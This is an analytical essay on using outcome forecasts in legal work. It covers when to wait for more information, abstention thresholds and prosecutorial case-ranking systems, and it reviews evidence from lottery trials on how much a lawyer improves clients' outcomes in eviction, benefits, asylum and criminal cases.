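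When the researchers analysed each side's briefs separately, the correlation was 0.189 for those opposing summary judgment and 0.177 for those supporting it, so the citations explain only 3% to 4% of the variation. They argue that the citations must carry a lot of information, because their model matched the simple rule without being given the side that wrote each brief. But one of its inputs was the success rate of similar briefs from the same side, which indirectly reveals whether the author was asking for summary judgment or opposing it.

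Even that may be slightly too high, because another input was the success rate of other briefs that cited the same decisions. As the study describes it, those briefs could include ones filed years later, as well as the opponent's brief in the same lawsuit. If the opponent lost, this side must have won.

One of the citations that best predicted success was *Hawkins v. PepsiCo*, in which an appeals court held that a personality conflict with a supervisor can be a legitimate reason for firing someone. An employer's lawyer cites that decision when the facts are similar, so the citation indicates the type of dispute, much like the bar association's allegation codes. An experienced employment lawyer might recognise the same type of dispute from a first interview with the worker. If so, some of the information in a late brief was already available on the first day to a lawyer who asked the right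 questions.

The study cannot confirm this because it has no early forecast for the same cases. Stiglitz's Supreme Court study has the right design, though for a very different court. It compares a model trained with transcripts of oral argument, where the justices question both sides, with one trained without them. The transcripts noticeably improved accuracy. They helped a great deal in predicting the votes of Justices Jackson and Sotomayor but hardly at all for Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett. The test covered only one term, with just over 50 cases.

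Oral argument may improve forecasts more than briefs do because the people who will decide the case ask the questions. The nearest equivalent in an ordinary lawsuit is an early ruling, such as a judge's refusal to dismiss the complaint. Lera and colleagues' data contain many such rulings, so comparing forecast accuracy just before and just after them would show whether a clinic should wait for a ruling.

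## Acting early or waiting for more information

Even when a later document would improve a forecast, waiting for it can cost more than the improvement is worth. A clinic can compare the two costs directly:

act now if (error rate now − error rate later) × cost of an error < cost of waiting

Suppose the clinic's forecasts are wrong for 20% of applicants at intake and would be wrong for 18% a month later, and that each error wastes 40 hours of attorney time. Waiting would prevent two errors in every 100 cases and save 80 hours, so it is worthwhile only if it adds less than 48 minutes of work per case. Phone calls, reminder letters and a second reading of the file could easily take longer than that.

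Whether to wait depends on which errors and delays the clinic counts. Forty hours may be a fair estimate of the loss from taking a hopeless case, but a tenant whom the clinic wrongly turns away may lose her home. If the clinic treats that as equal to 400 lost hours, and both of the errors that waiting could prevent are wrongful refusals, waiting is worth 8 hours a case. But a tenant with a court date in ten days can't wait a month, and the clinic will overlook that harm if it counts only its own hours.

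The rule also uses averages, but a document that is useless in one case may be decisive in another. Suppose an applicant has a 60% chance of winning, and that taking a losing case or refusing a winning one means a loss of 40 hours. If the clinic takes the case now, its expected loss is 0.4 × 40 = 16 hours. The landlord's rent ledger will arrive in a week, and it is equally likely to raise the applicant's chance to 90% or lower it to 30%. The clinic would take the case at 90% and refuse it at 30%, with expected losses of 4 and 12 hours, or 8 on average. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the delay itself causes a loss of less than 8 hours.

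If the ledger could only move the chance to 70% or 50%, the clinic would have no reason to refuse the case either way, and its expected loss would still average 16 hours. The ledger would then be worth nothing, because new information is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision.

### Research on early classification

Computer scientists study this trade-off under the name early classification. A system receives measurements one at a time, for example from a hospital monitor, and at each step it either predicts the outcome or waits for more data. Renault, Bondu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Classification of Time Series*, write the cost of a prediction made at time t as:

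cost = C_m(ŷ | y) + C_d(t)

Here C_m is the cost of predicting ŷ when the true outcome is y, and C_d is the cost of waiting until t. The best time to predict is when the total cost is lowest, but nobody can identify that time until all the data have arrived. A system therefore has to estimate whether waiting will lower the total cost.

Renault and colleagues compared nine published methods with three simple rules: predict at once, wait until the end, or predict as soon as the most likely outcome's probability passes a threshold. They used 77 standard datasets, such as sensor readings and traffic counts, none of which involved legal cases. When all errors carried the same penalty and the penalty for delay rose steadily, the threshold rule was among the four best methods. Predicting at once and waiting until the end also beat most of the published methods in about 70% of the penalty settings.

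In a second test, the penalty for missing a rare event was 100 times the penalty for a false alarm, and the penalty for delay rose slowly at first and then steeply. The best method overall was Economy, which estimates future penalties and predicts only when no later time appears to carry a lower one. The threshold rule still did fairly well because it usually predicted before the steep rise began. Legal deadlines create a similar pattern, since a week's delay may do a tenant little harm until the day her answer to the court is due. A clinic could reasonably start with a threshold and a fixed deadline for deciding.

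The researchers deliberately chose datasets on which predictions improved over time. When predictions don't improve, the best policy is to predict at once. This may be the case for civil lawsuits, if the accuracy of Lera and colleagues' forecasts stayed as flat over time as their average certainty did.

Costs can also change after a clinic has set its rule. An attorney's hour becomes more valuable when a lawyer resigns or evictions surge. *Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Cost Regimes* (Renault, Cornuéjols and colleagues, 2026) used artificial data to test systems that keep the same forecasting model but adjust when to act on it as costs change. The adjustments helped, but some of the methods require data on how each case continues after the decision, and a clinic seldom learns what happened to the people it turned away.

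### Acting on confident forecasts and holding the rest

A clinic can also act on some forecasts and leave the other cases to a lawyer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys models that can decline to make a prediction. It distinguishes ambiguous cases, where similar past cases ended differently, from novel ones, which are unlike anything in the training data. A low probability for the most likely outcome can indicate ambiguity. Novelty needs a separate check, because a model may assign a high probability to one outcome even in the first eviction case under a new statute.

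Chow's rule gives a standard threshold for ambiguous cases. *Towards Reliable Time Series Forecasting under Future Uncertainty* (2025) states that a model should abstain whenever its top probability is below 1 − c, where c is the loss from abstaining and the loss from an error is 1. If an error wastes 40 hours and a lawyer's review takes 4, c is 0.1 and the clinic should act only on forecasts of at least 90%. This assumes that the lawyer is always right. If the lawyer is wrong in one case out of ten, each review uses an average of 4 + 0.1 × 40 = 8 hours, and the threshold falls to 80%.

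A high threshold may leave the lawyers with nearly all their work, since only about one in twenty of the civil lawsuit forecasts passed 90%. Researchers therefore report both coverage, the share of cases in which the model makes a prediction, and risk, its error rate on those cases. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk.

The threshold works only if the model is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. *The Craft of Selective Prediction* (Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tested this on decided cases from the European Court of Human Rights, using 80 combinations of language model, training method and confidence measure for each of three tasks. Larger models were more accurate but tended to be overconfident. The most reliable confidence measures came from running a model repeatedly, with random parts switched off each time, and checking how much its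 answers varied.

In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026), who works for the legal AI company JudicialMind, tested abstention on 1,000 decided cases from the same court. The system uses conformal prediction, a method that uses past cases to set cut-offs for ruling out outcomes, so that the remaining outcomes include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. If only one outcome remains, the system predicts it. Otherwise, it sends the case to a person. After tuning, 96.8% of its predictions were right, up from 85.9%, and it sent a person 96.3% of the cases it would have got wrong.

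Saka also reports that the tuned system's uncaught errors amounted to 0.5% of all cases. Together, these figures imply that the system decided only about one case in six, and that it would have been wrong about 13.5% of the time if it had decided every case. The Court found a violation in 89.8% of the cases, so always predicting a violation would have been wrong only 10.2% of the time. The system was therefore useful for choosing which cases to leave to a person, but not for predicting the outcome of every case.

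Better language models would not necessarily change this. On a balanced sample of 200 cases, GPT-5.5 had an AUC of 0.85 and Claude Opus 4.8 had 0.83, while a simple model based on word frequencies had 0.84. On pending cases, the system would probably have to abstain more often. Conformal prediction also assumes that new cases resemble the ones used to set the cut-offs, and that assumption would not have held in the immigration courts in 2025.

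*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that models may abstain more often for women and people from racialised communities, and that the effect on these groups depends on how well humans decide those cases without the model.

### Reviewing felony arrests after eight hours

In *Guiding Prosecutorial Decisions with an Interpretable Statistical Model*, Lin, Chohlas-Wood and Goel (2019) designed a complete system around an early forecast. In the unnamed US city they studied, police hold most people in jail after a felony arrest while prosecutors decide whether to charge them. Prosecutors have 48 hours, excluding weekends and holidays. They never charged 47% of the people in the cases studied. Of the people they never charged, 96% spent at least 24 hours in jail and 30% at least 72.

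Most of this delay produces little new information. Prosecutors usually wait for a final summary from the police, which arrives close to the deadline and mainly restates earlier reports. In 90% of cases, all the other reports arrive within eight hours of booking. Lin and colleagues therefore set their cut-off at eight hours.

Each morning, the office would take the cases that had passed the cut-off and rank them by likelihood of dismissal. After finishing their required work, attorneys would use any spare time to review the cases at the top. If an attorney agreed that a case was likely to fail, the sheriff would release the person that evening. The attorney would review the case again when the police summary arrived and could still bring charges, though the police might then have to make a new arrest.

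The ranking comes from a checklist that a clerk could complete by hand. A higher score means that dismissal is more likely.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting score | 4 |
| Each felony case filed against the person in the last 12 months | −1 |
| Gang-related incident | −1 |
| Elderly victim | −1 |
| Each assault charge, except domestic violence | −1 |
| Each drug charge | −1 |
| Each theft charge | −2 |
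| Exactly two charges | −2 |
| Three or more charges | −4 |

Suppose police arrest a man for one theft and one assault, six months after prosecutors filed a felony case against him. He starts with 4 points and loses 1 for the earlier case, 1 for the assault, 2 for the theft and 2 for having exactly two charges. His score is −2. A man with a single assault charge and none of the other factors would score 3, so an attorney would look at his case sooner.

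Lin and colleagues trained their models on arrests from 2013 and 2014 and tested them on arrests from 2015 and 2016. The checklist had an AUC of 0.75. The best model, which used boosted decision trees and added details from the police reports, reached 0.83. In a simulation on past cases, however, the checklist and the best model would have saved similar amounts of jail time. With five early reviews a day, using the checklist would have meant up to 35% less time in jail for people whose cases prosecutors eventually dismissed.

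The difference may be small partly because five reviews a day would cover roughly two-fifths of the arrests in the test data, which contain about 12 a day. Even a random selection of that size would include about two-fifths of the people whom prosecutors would never charge. Lin and colleagues do not compare the checklist with random selection, so it is unclear how much of the 35% comes from the ranking and how much from reviewing cases earlier.

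The estimate also assumes that attorneys would recognise every case they would eventually dismiss. If they recognised only 70% of these cases at the early review, the saving would fall to about 25%. Attorneys could also dismiss cases that would have led to charges, as just over 20% of cases with the top score of 4 did. The simulation does not subtract the cost of releasing and rearresting people in those cases.

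The checklist predicts whether a case will be dismissed and does not measure danger. Domestic violence does not count as an assault charge on the checklist, so a person arrested on a single domestic violence charge can get the top score. Such cases may fail for lack of witnesses or physical evidence even when the victim is at serious risk, which is a good reason for an attorney to make the decision.

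Lin and colleagues found little sign that longer detention prevents later crime. They compared people with similar records and found that within a year, police had rearrested 33% of those who spent one night in jail and 32% of those who spent two or more. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2 to 4 percentage points. This comparison doesn't measure the risk to a particular victim in the first days after release.

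Prosecutors told the researchers that they could handle five to ten extra cases a day. But a full review takes one to two hours, and many of these cases would need a second look. Most of the benefit goes to the person in jail, so an office that considers only its own workload has little reason to act early.

### Ranking a backlog in Mexico

*Designing AI for Prosecutorial Governance* (Sobrino, Hernández and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranking system that the researchers developed with the state prosecutor's office in Zacatecas, Mexico. The office receives about 1,830 new cases a month and resolves fewer than 1,000. Each week, the model ranks the intake unit's open cases and lists the 300 most likely to leave the unit within six months. A case can leave when prosecutors close it or transfer it to another unit, so the model does not predict whether anyone will be charged or convicted.

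The model's inputs include the type of crime, whether the police had already arrested a suspect, and the workload and past closure rates of the prosecutor and unit. Inputs describing what has happened since the case opened contributed much more than facts known at intake, so the model is mostly suited to later stages of a case. The best single predictor is how often the system logged the case as "initiated" in the past year, which happens when a new unit receives it.

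The researchers trained the model only on data available before each prediction date. On average, about 220 of the 300 listed cases left the unit within six months, compared with about 76 when they ranked cases by how often each type of crime had been resolved. The same approach worked much less well in a unit that handles crimes with no identified suspect, where few cases finish quickly.

A case that is already moving may finish without any help, so a correct prediction does not show that the list is useful. Sobrino and colleagues designed a randomised trial to test whether it is. Each week for six weeks, they would take the 600 cases most likely to finish and mark a random half for priority review. If 70% of the unmarked cases finished within six months, priority review could raise that share by at most 30 percentage points, though it might also help cases that would have finished anyway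 to finish sooner.

It is unclear how far the office has put the system into use. Sobrino and colleagues write that they share the lists with staff and refer to an "ongoing" trial, but elsewhere they describe the trial as planned and say the system needs testing before routine use. They report no trial results.

Waiting for better information is no use if the legal time limit for prosecution passes in the meantime. Of the 1,000 cases ranked least likely to finish, about 319 appeared to have passed the limit. This figure is rough because the database does not record the exact offence or every event that can interrupt the time limit. Under stricter and looser assumptions, it ranged from about 110 to 652.

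### Why reversible decisions need less accurate forecasts

The accuracy a decision requires depends on what happens when the forecast is wrong. Let p be the probability that the forecast is right, G the gain from acting early on a correct forecast, and L the loss from acting on a wrong one. Acting early is worthwhile if pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which means that:

p > L / (G + L)

Being able to reverse a decision reduces L, but only if somebody notices the error in time. If q is the chance of that, R the cost of putting the error right and F the full harm if nobody does, then:

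L = qR + (1 − q)F

Suppose deciding at intake saves the clinic 4 hours of further interviews. The clinic considers the harm of wrongly refusing a client equivalent to 76 hours, while correcting the mistake in time would take 4 hours.

| Decision based on a forecast that the client will lose | Chance of catching an error | Expected loss from an error | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final refusal | 0% | 76 hours | 95% |
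| Refusal with a right to ask for review | 50% | 40 hours | 91% |
| Refusal that a lawyer usually rechecks | 90% | 11.2 hours | 74% |
| Place on hold until a lawyer rechecks the file | 100% | 4 hours | 50% |

A right of review that catches half of the errors barely lowers the accuracy a forecast needs. Many people whom a clinic turns away will not know that the forecast was wrong, or will miss a court deadline before they can challenge it. In Lin and colleagues' system, by contrast, an attorney rechecks every early release when the police summary arrives, whether or not anyone complains. This makes a less accurate ranking acceptable, although arresting the person again cannot undo any harm done to a victim in the meantime.

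Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. A prosecutor can release a person and charge her later, but cannot give back two nights in jail or a job she lost because of them. Similarly, a clinic that holds a tenant's file for a week before rechecking it has in effect refused the case if the hearing was on the third day.

Research on early classification supports allowing decisions to be changed. *Early and Revocable Time Series Classification* (Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues, 2021) compared systems that could revise their predictions with one that could not, counting penalties for errors, delay and each change of prediction. On 34 datasets, revising an initial prediction would have helped in only 3% of cases when the penalty for delay was low and 8% when it was moderate. Even so, the systems that could revise had significantly lower total penalties over a wide range of settings. They lost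 this advantage when the penalty for a change was more than about a tenth of the penalty for an error.

The clinic could therefore use a fairly weak forecast to decide which files its lawyers read first, as long as they read the rest before any deadline passes. It would need a much more accurate forecast to refuse people without a lawyer reading their files. To check whether its forecasts are that accurate, it could have lawyers read a random sample of the files the model would have rejected.

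## Choosing which clients and cases get a lawyer's time

A contingency-fee firm, which earns a share of the money its clients win, can choose cases by their chance of success. A legal clinic that did the same would often assign its lawyers to people who would have won without them. The clinic needs to know the benefit of counsel, which is how much a lawyer changes a client's chance of a good outcome. This is much harder to estimate than the chance itself, because nobody can observe the same case both with and without a lawyer.

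### Who uses forecasts, and who might

The best-documented users of outcome prediction have money at stake. Alexander reports that Morgan & Morgan, a very large US injury firm, analyses data on past settlements and court proceedings to decide how to build each case. Some insurers are also investing in prediction, as are litigation funders, which pay for lawsuits in return for a share of the proceeds. These organisations keep their models private, so outsiders cannot tell how often a forecast changes a decision.

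Much of the 2026 evidence about plaintiffs' firms comes from their opponents. *AI Is Making Litigation Profitable at Smaller Claim Sizes* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites Ashley Fetyko, a lawyer at a firm that defends insurers, who says plaintiffs' firms use AI to find the cases most likely to produce enormous jury awards and then concentrate their resources on those. *The Big Data/AI 'Revolution' Is Driving up Verdicts, Settlements* (Rabb, 2026) describes online mock juries of up to 1,200 people and software that gathers information on potential jurors, but these methods mostly concern how to try cases a firm has already accepted. Insurers also have an interest in blaming rising payouts on their opponents' technology, and Rabb could not reach Morgan & Morgan for comment.

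Alexander found few tools for people who cannot afford a lawyer. A legal aid provider in Philadelphia uses software to check whether a client can have a criminal record expunged, and a law school clinic in Pittsburgh built a questionnaire that parents in child support cases can use to check whether they have grounds for an appeal. Both tools appear to apply fixed rules rather than learn from past outcomes. Court data on evictions and benefit appeals is hard to obtain, and analysing it would earn little money. Alexander knew of no study of how prediction tools affect which clients lawyers accept.

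Forecasting is still mostly a proposal for asylum clinics and public defenders. The asylum researchers tested their models on past decisions, not on a clinic's applicants. A public defender's office could use a forecast to decide which clients get an investigator, much as prosecutors could use the ranked review lists described in the previous section.

### When a contingency-fee firm should accept a case

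Let p be the chance of winning with the firm's help, s the firm's share of the damages, D the damages and C the firm's cost of handling the case. The firm expects to make money if:

p × s × D > C, or p > C / (s × D)

A firm that charges a one-third contingency fee and expects to spend $15,000 on a $90,000 claim would receive $30,000 if it won, so it should accept the case if the chance of winning is above 50%. It should never accept a $45,000 claim with the same costs, because even a certain win would only cover them. This is why a worker with an excellent claim for a few thousand dollars in unpaid wages may struggle to find a lawyer.

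PYMNTS reports that generative AI is making it cheaper to build a case. If the firm's costs fell to $7,500, the threshold for the $90,000 claim would drop to a 25% chance of winning, and the $45,000 claim would become worth taking if the chance of winning were above 50%.

Most cases settle, so a firm would replace p × D with the average amount it expects to recover. Its time is also limited, so it should prefer the cases with the highest expected profit per hour. A case that yields $6,000 in profit for 40 hours' work is better than one that yields $9,000 for 100 hours. Individual forecasts can be uncertain as long as they are calibrated, because a firm with hundreds of cases can cover its losses from its wins. Alexander suggests that better forecasts could help firms take on riskier cases by letting them balance those against safer ones.

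An insurer on the other side makes a similar calculation. If it has a 50% chance of losing $90,000 and a trial would cost it $15,000, it should pay up to $60,000 to settle.

All of these calculations use the chance of winning and leave out what would have happened without the lawyer. That makes sense for the firm, which earns the same fee from a client who would have won anyway.

### Why a clinic needs a different rule

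The contingency-fee rule fails immediately for most of a clinic's work. A tenant who defeats an eviction usually wins no damages, so D is zero and no chance of winning is high enough. A clinic might drop the money from the formula and simply choose the applicants most likely to win, but this also gives poor results. Suppose it has two lawyers, each with time for one of these four clients:

| Client | Chance without a lawyer | Chance with a lawyer | Benefit of counsel |
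|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The number of extra wins depends on how the clinic chooses:

| How the clinic chooses two clients | Clients | Extra expected wins | Expected win rate of those represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest chance of winning | A and B | 0.35 | 82.5% |
| Greatest benefit of counsel | B and C | 0.55 | 62.5% |
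| Lowest chance of winning | C and D | 0.30 | 35% |
| Lottery | Any two | 0.325 | 58.75% |

Choosing clients by their chance of winning is barely better than a lottery, even though the forecasts in this example are perfect. It gives a lawyer to Client A, who gains almost nothing from having one. Choosing the clients in the most trouble is slightly worse than a lottery, because D will probably lose with or without a lawyer.

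The last column shows why a clinic might choose badly without noticing. The clinic's win rate is highest when it represents A and B, but it does much more good by representing B and C. A funder that judges clinics by win rate would therefore reward the wrong choice.

A fuller rule would multiply each client's benefit by what is at stake and divide by the hours the case will take. If B's case needs 40 hours and C's needs 20, with a home at stake in both, C should come first because each hour on C's case adds 0.0125 expected wins, compared with 0.0075 for B's.

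### The merits test in English legal aid

Lawyers in England and Wales already make forecasts of this kind when a client applies for civil legal aid. The Civil Legal Aid (Merits Criteria) Regulations 2013 sort a case's prospects of success into bands, such as "very good" for a chance of at least 80%. Cases below 50%, and "borderline" cases where disputed facts or law prevent an estimate, generally fail the test. There are exceptions, for example for some cases in which the client could become homeless. For an ordinary damages claim, the likely damages must also exceed the likely costs by a margin that depends on the band:

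| Prospects of success | Required ratio of damages to costs | Expected damages per £1 of costs at the bottom of the band |
|---|---|---|
| Very good (80% or more) | More than 1 to 1 | £0.80 |
| Good (60% to 80%) | 2 to 1 | £1.20 |
| Moderate (50% to 60%) | 4 to 1 | £2.00 |

A firm that cared only about average returns would require the same expected damages for every pound it spent, whatever the chance of winning. The English test requires more expected damages per pound as the chance of winning falls, so it is a more cautious way to spend public money than the contingency-fee rule.

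The bands describe the chance of winning, not how much a lawyer would improve it. If a lawyer grades the four clients by how they would do with representation, A, B and C all reach 50%, and A gets the best grade despite needing a lawyer least. A separate criterion is whether the case needs representation at all, given factors such as the complexity of the issues. That comes closer to the benefit of having a lawyer, but it does not require a numerical estimate. The test also sets a minimum standard without ranking the cases that pass, so a law centre with too many eligible clients still has to choose among them.

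### What happens when a lottery assigns the lawyers

The most reliable way to measure the benefit of counsel is to offer lawyers to randomly chosen applicants and compare their results with those of the other applicants. Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, did this with the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, a student-run clinic that represented people in appeals over unemployment benefits. The clinic had more applicants than it could help, so the researchers randomly decided who would get an offer. The others received the names of other providers, and some found help elsewhere. The trial therefore measured the effect of the clinic's offer, which may be smaller than the effect of having a representative.

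Of the 207 applicants, 78 received an offer. About 76% of those with an offer won, compared with 72% of those without one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −6 to 16 percentage points, or from −6 to 9 after adjusting for applicants' characteristics. A small benefit from the offer is quite possible, but a large one is unlikely.

The offer also delayed the decision by about two weeks, which matters to people with no income, particularly those who would have won anyway. The researchers suggest that the hearings may have been easy to handle without a lawyer, or that people who managed to find the clinic were unusually capable. Neither explanation would mean that the students represented their clients badly.

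After each telephone interview, the students rated the strength of the case, the client's ability to help with it and the preparation time it would need. The clinic had previously used these criteria to choose its clients. Adding the ratings to the analysis did not change the results or make them more precise, which suggests that the ratings did little to predict who would win. Greiner and Pattanayak think it may be hard to tell from a telephone interview alone whether a lawyer would make a difference.

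Two trials of eviction cases in Massachusetts reached different results. *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2013) found that about two-thirds of tenants offered full representation in a district court kept their homes, compared with one-third of the others. *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) found no significant effect on any important outcome in a housing court. Each trial had fewer than 200 cases. In both, tenants who did not get full representation had access to limited help, so the trials measured what full representation adds to that help. This is the right comparison for a clinic deciding whether a client needs a lawyer for the whole case or only for a day.

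### When the benefit depends on something else

A larger trial in Memphis found that the benefit can change within months. *Legal Assistance for Evictions* (Caspi and Rafkin, 2024) compared 307 tenants who were offered a lawyer with 833 who were not. Having a lawyer reduced the share of tenants with an eviction judgment within 180 days by 22.5 percentage points, from 61%.

During the first part of the trial, a pandemic-era fund paid tenants' overdue rent, but it closed in January 2023. Lawyers reduced judgments by about 37 points while the fund was open and by only 8 points afterwards, a reduction that could easily be due to chance. After the fund closed, lawyers could still delay quick evictions. Lawyers had made tenants much more likely to receive money from the fund, and Caspi and Rafkin conclude that this was the main reason for the larger effect. The fund did not close at random, so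 something else could have changed at the same time, but they looked for other explanations and found none.

A model trained on cases from 2022 would have greatly overestimated how much a lawyer could help a tenant in 2023. Forecasts of winning also go out of date, but a clinic can detect this by checking its clients' results. It would need a comparison group to detect a sharp drop in the benefit of having a lawyer.

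The trial also leaves open whether these tenants needed a lawyer or just someone to help them claim the money. Brodie and Bowman (2023) argue for sending unpaid-rent cases to assistance programmes staffed by advocates who are not lawyers, so that lawyers can concentrate on evictions with disputed facts or new questions of law. The Memphis trial did not compare lawyers with other advocates, so it cannot show how well this would work.

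Some programmes already ration lawyers' time by how much a lawyer would help, without using a predictive model. *Right to Counsel* (2025) reports that a Memphis pilot turned away 327 tenants because the rent fund had already approved them. Landlords had to dismiss the eviction in exchange for the money, so a lawyer would have had little to do. A list that ranked tenants by their chance of keeping their homes would have put these tenants near the top.

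A lawyer may help clients in ways other than preventing a judgment, and a clinic that counts only wins would miss those benefits. After the fund had closed, Caspi and Rafkin asked applicants to choose between a lawyer and various amounts of cash. On average, applicants valued the lawyer at $691, about twice the $250 to $350 that one cost, and 63% said a lawyer would reduce stress.

Researchers can also learn from programmes that reach some places before others. Cassidy and Currie studied New York City's gradual introduction of free lawyers for low-income tenants in *The Effects of Legal Representation on Tenant Outcomes in Housing Court* (2022). Tenants who gained access were less likely to face a judgment giving the landlord possession, and they owed less money. This is weaker evidence than a lottery would provide, partly because landlords and tenants in areas the programme had not yet reached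 may have changed their behaviour too.

### Seeing a public defender sooner

A public defender's office can also choose whom to see first. In *The Effect of a Pre-Arraignment Legal Representation Pilot on Pretrial Release*, Lacoe, Fischer and Raphael (2024) studied a pilot in Santa Clara County, California, that gave people a public defender immediately after arrest instead of waiting until arraignment, the hearing at which a court formally presents the charges. The pilot ran one day a week, and the day rotated, so the researchers could compare people booked on pilot days with similar people booked on other days.

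Participants were 28 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to get out of jail before trial and 36 points more likely to have their cases dismissed. Both groups could have a public defender, so these figures measure the benefit of an earlier start. They are very large, and I would want to see them repeated elsewhere before relying on their exact size. The service ran one day a week, so lawyers may have given each client more attention than they could if it ran every day.

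The pilot offered early help to everyone eligible on the chosen day, without trying to predict who would benefit most. If the average benefit is anywhere near this large, reaching more people soon after arrest may matter more than ranking them by predicted benefit.

### Why raw asylum figures mislead

According to TRAC's *Asylum Representation Rates Have Fallen Amid Rising Denial Rates*, judges denied asylum to 54.4% of applicants with lawyers in fiscal year 2017 and 90.0% of those without. TRAC describes the odds of winning as five times higher with representation. This gap does not by itself show how much a lawyer helps, though a clinic could easily read it that way.

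Part of that gap comes from who gets a lawyer. Clinics look for strong claims, private lawyers need clients who can pay, and an applicant has to be organised enough to find either. TRAC's own figures for earlier years suggest that this matters:

| Fiscal year | Share without a lawyer | Denied, with a lawyer | Denied, without a lawyer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 28% | 54.9% | 73.2% | 18 points |
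| 2012 | 16% | 35.8% | 90.6% | 55 points |

The gap between applicants with and without lawyers tripled in eleven years, but lawyers are unlikely to have become three times as useful. Over the same period, the overall denial rate fell from 60.0% to 44.5%, yet people without lawyers did worse. One likely reason is that more applicants with strong claims found lawyers, so those without lawyers became a smaller group with weaker claims. Changes in the law or in the mix of nationalities could also have contributed.

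The two groups certainly differ in nationality. From 2012 to 2017, Chinese applicants, who usually won, made up 28% of those with lawyers and only 5% of those without. For Mexican applicants, who usually lost, the shares were 9% and 21%. Comparing people of the same nationality removes this problem but leaves the others. The gap was 61 points for Chinese applicants and 15 for Mexicans. Asylum law is complicated, so the benefit of a lawyer may well be large, but neither figure measures how much a clinic's next client would gain.

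Selection can also make lawyers look harmful. Greiner and Pattanayak point out that in about half of the studies of juvenile courts, children with lawyers received harsher outcomes than those without. This is probably because judges appointed lawyers when they already expected to lock the child up. In unemployment appeals, an earlier non-randomised study found that people with representatives were 19 to 24 percentage points more likely to win, while the Harvard trial found a difference of about 5 points that could be due to chance.

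Adding more variables to a model does not reliably fix this, because court files rarely record how persistent or articulate a person is. If a developer trains one model on clients with lawyers and another on people without them, the gap between the two forecasts will look like the benefit of counsel but will also include the effects of all these differences.

### Can a model predict who benefits most?

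A clinic needs to know how the benefit of having a lawyer varies from client to client, which is even harder to measure than the average benefit. Suppose a clinic has 200 applicants, 100 with each of two types of case, and holds a lottery to offer lawyers to half of each group. If about half of the clients win their cases, the margin of error on the benefit for each type is about 20 percentage points. The margin on the difference between the two types is about 28 points, so the clinic could not reliably tell a benefit of 30 points from one of 5. Reducing the margin on the difference to 10 points would take about 1,500 applicants.

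The same problem has arisen in trials outside law. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, used data from five randomised trials, including a job training programme and an experiment with smaller school classes. They compared choosing the people at greatest risk of a bad outcome with choosing those predicted by a model to benefit most. Choosing by predicted benefit was clearly better only in the school experiment. In the others, the available data were not enough for the model to predict who would benefit.

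The researchers then gave the model partial access to the real outcomes, to simulate a much better forecast. Choosing by benefit now did far better in all five settings, and usually kept its advantage even when the researchers deliberately biased the data. These results probably exaggerate what is achievable, because real outcomes depend partly on luck that no model could predict. But they suggest that the main obstacle is a lack of good data, and that a clinic could gain a lot by getting it.

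Some clinics may want to help the people in the most danger even if others would benefit more. Sharma and Wilder also found that, where choosing by benefit worked at all, choosing by risk usually became the better policy only if the decision-maker cared at least 4.5 times as much about a fairly high-risk person as about a fairly low-risk one.

A clinic could start collecting the data it needs by filling some of its places by lottery. In the example of the four clients, a lottery added 0.325 expected wins and choosing by the chance of winning added 0.35, so a clinic that currently chooses likely winners would lose very little. Lawyers could remove hopeless cases and emergencies from the lottery, but only before the draw. The clinic would also need outcomes for people who did not get a place. Several clinics could pool their results to reach a useful number of cases.

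### Better forecasts or more lawyers?

Providing lawyers to a few more clients may do more good than accurately forecasting how much each client would benefit from one. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2023) compares the two using a "prediction-access ratio", the gain from a small increase in capacity divided by the gain from a small improvement in prediction. If both changes cost the same, a ratio above 1 means that adding capacity does more good.

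Perdomo's simplest model assumes that the benefit follows a bell curve. For a clinic with 100 applicants, this gives:

extra wins = 100 × (α × m + r × s × h)

Here α is the share of applicants the clinic represents, m is the average benefit, s is the standard deviation of the benefit, and r is the correlation between the forecast and the true benefit. The last term, h, is the height of a standard bell curve at the cut-off, and equals 0.28 when the clinic takes the top 20%. Suppose the average benefit is 16 percentage points and the standard deviation is 12, roughly the values for the four clients above.

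| Clients represented | Correlation of forecast with benefit | Extra wins per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 (a lottery) | 3.2 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| 22 | 0.3 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 1 (perfect) | 6.6 |
| 33 | 0.3 | 6.6 |

Raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.4 adds slightly less benefit than representing two more people, though it would be a real achievement for a developer. A perfect forecast is worth about 13 more places. If the clinic handles 100 applicants a month and a lawyer costs $250 to $350 a case, as in Memphis, it should pay at most about $6,000 to $8,400 a year for the improvement from 0.3 to 0.4. The improvement is worth more where a case costs thousands of dollars. Many clinics could also share the cost of one model, but each has to pay for its own lawyers.

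Capacity matters even more when places are very scarce. In Perdomo's model, a small increase in capacity helps about r/α times as much as an equal increase in the correlation, where r is the correlation and α is the share of applicants reached. A programme that reaches 5% of applicants with a correlation of 0.3 would therefore gain about six times as much from one more percentage point of capacity as from an increase of 0.01 in the correlation.

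The model assumes that the service helps most people, that the clinic knows its costs, and that the forecast predicts benefit. The last assumption makes prediction look more useful than it often is, because most legal models forecast the chance of winning. Among the four clients above, the correlation between the chance of winning with a lawyer and the benefit of having one is only about 0.16, so a developer could make such a model much more accurate without helping the clinic choose better.

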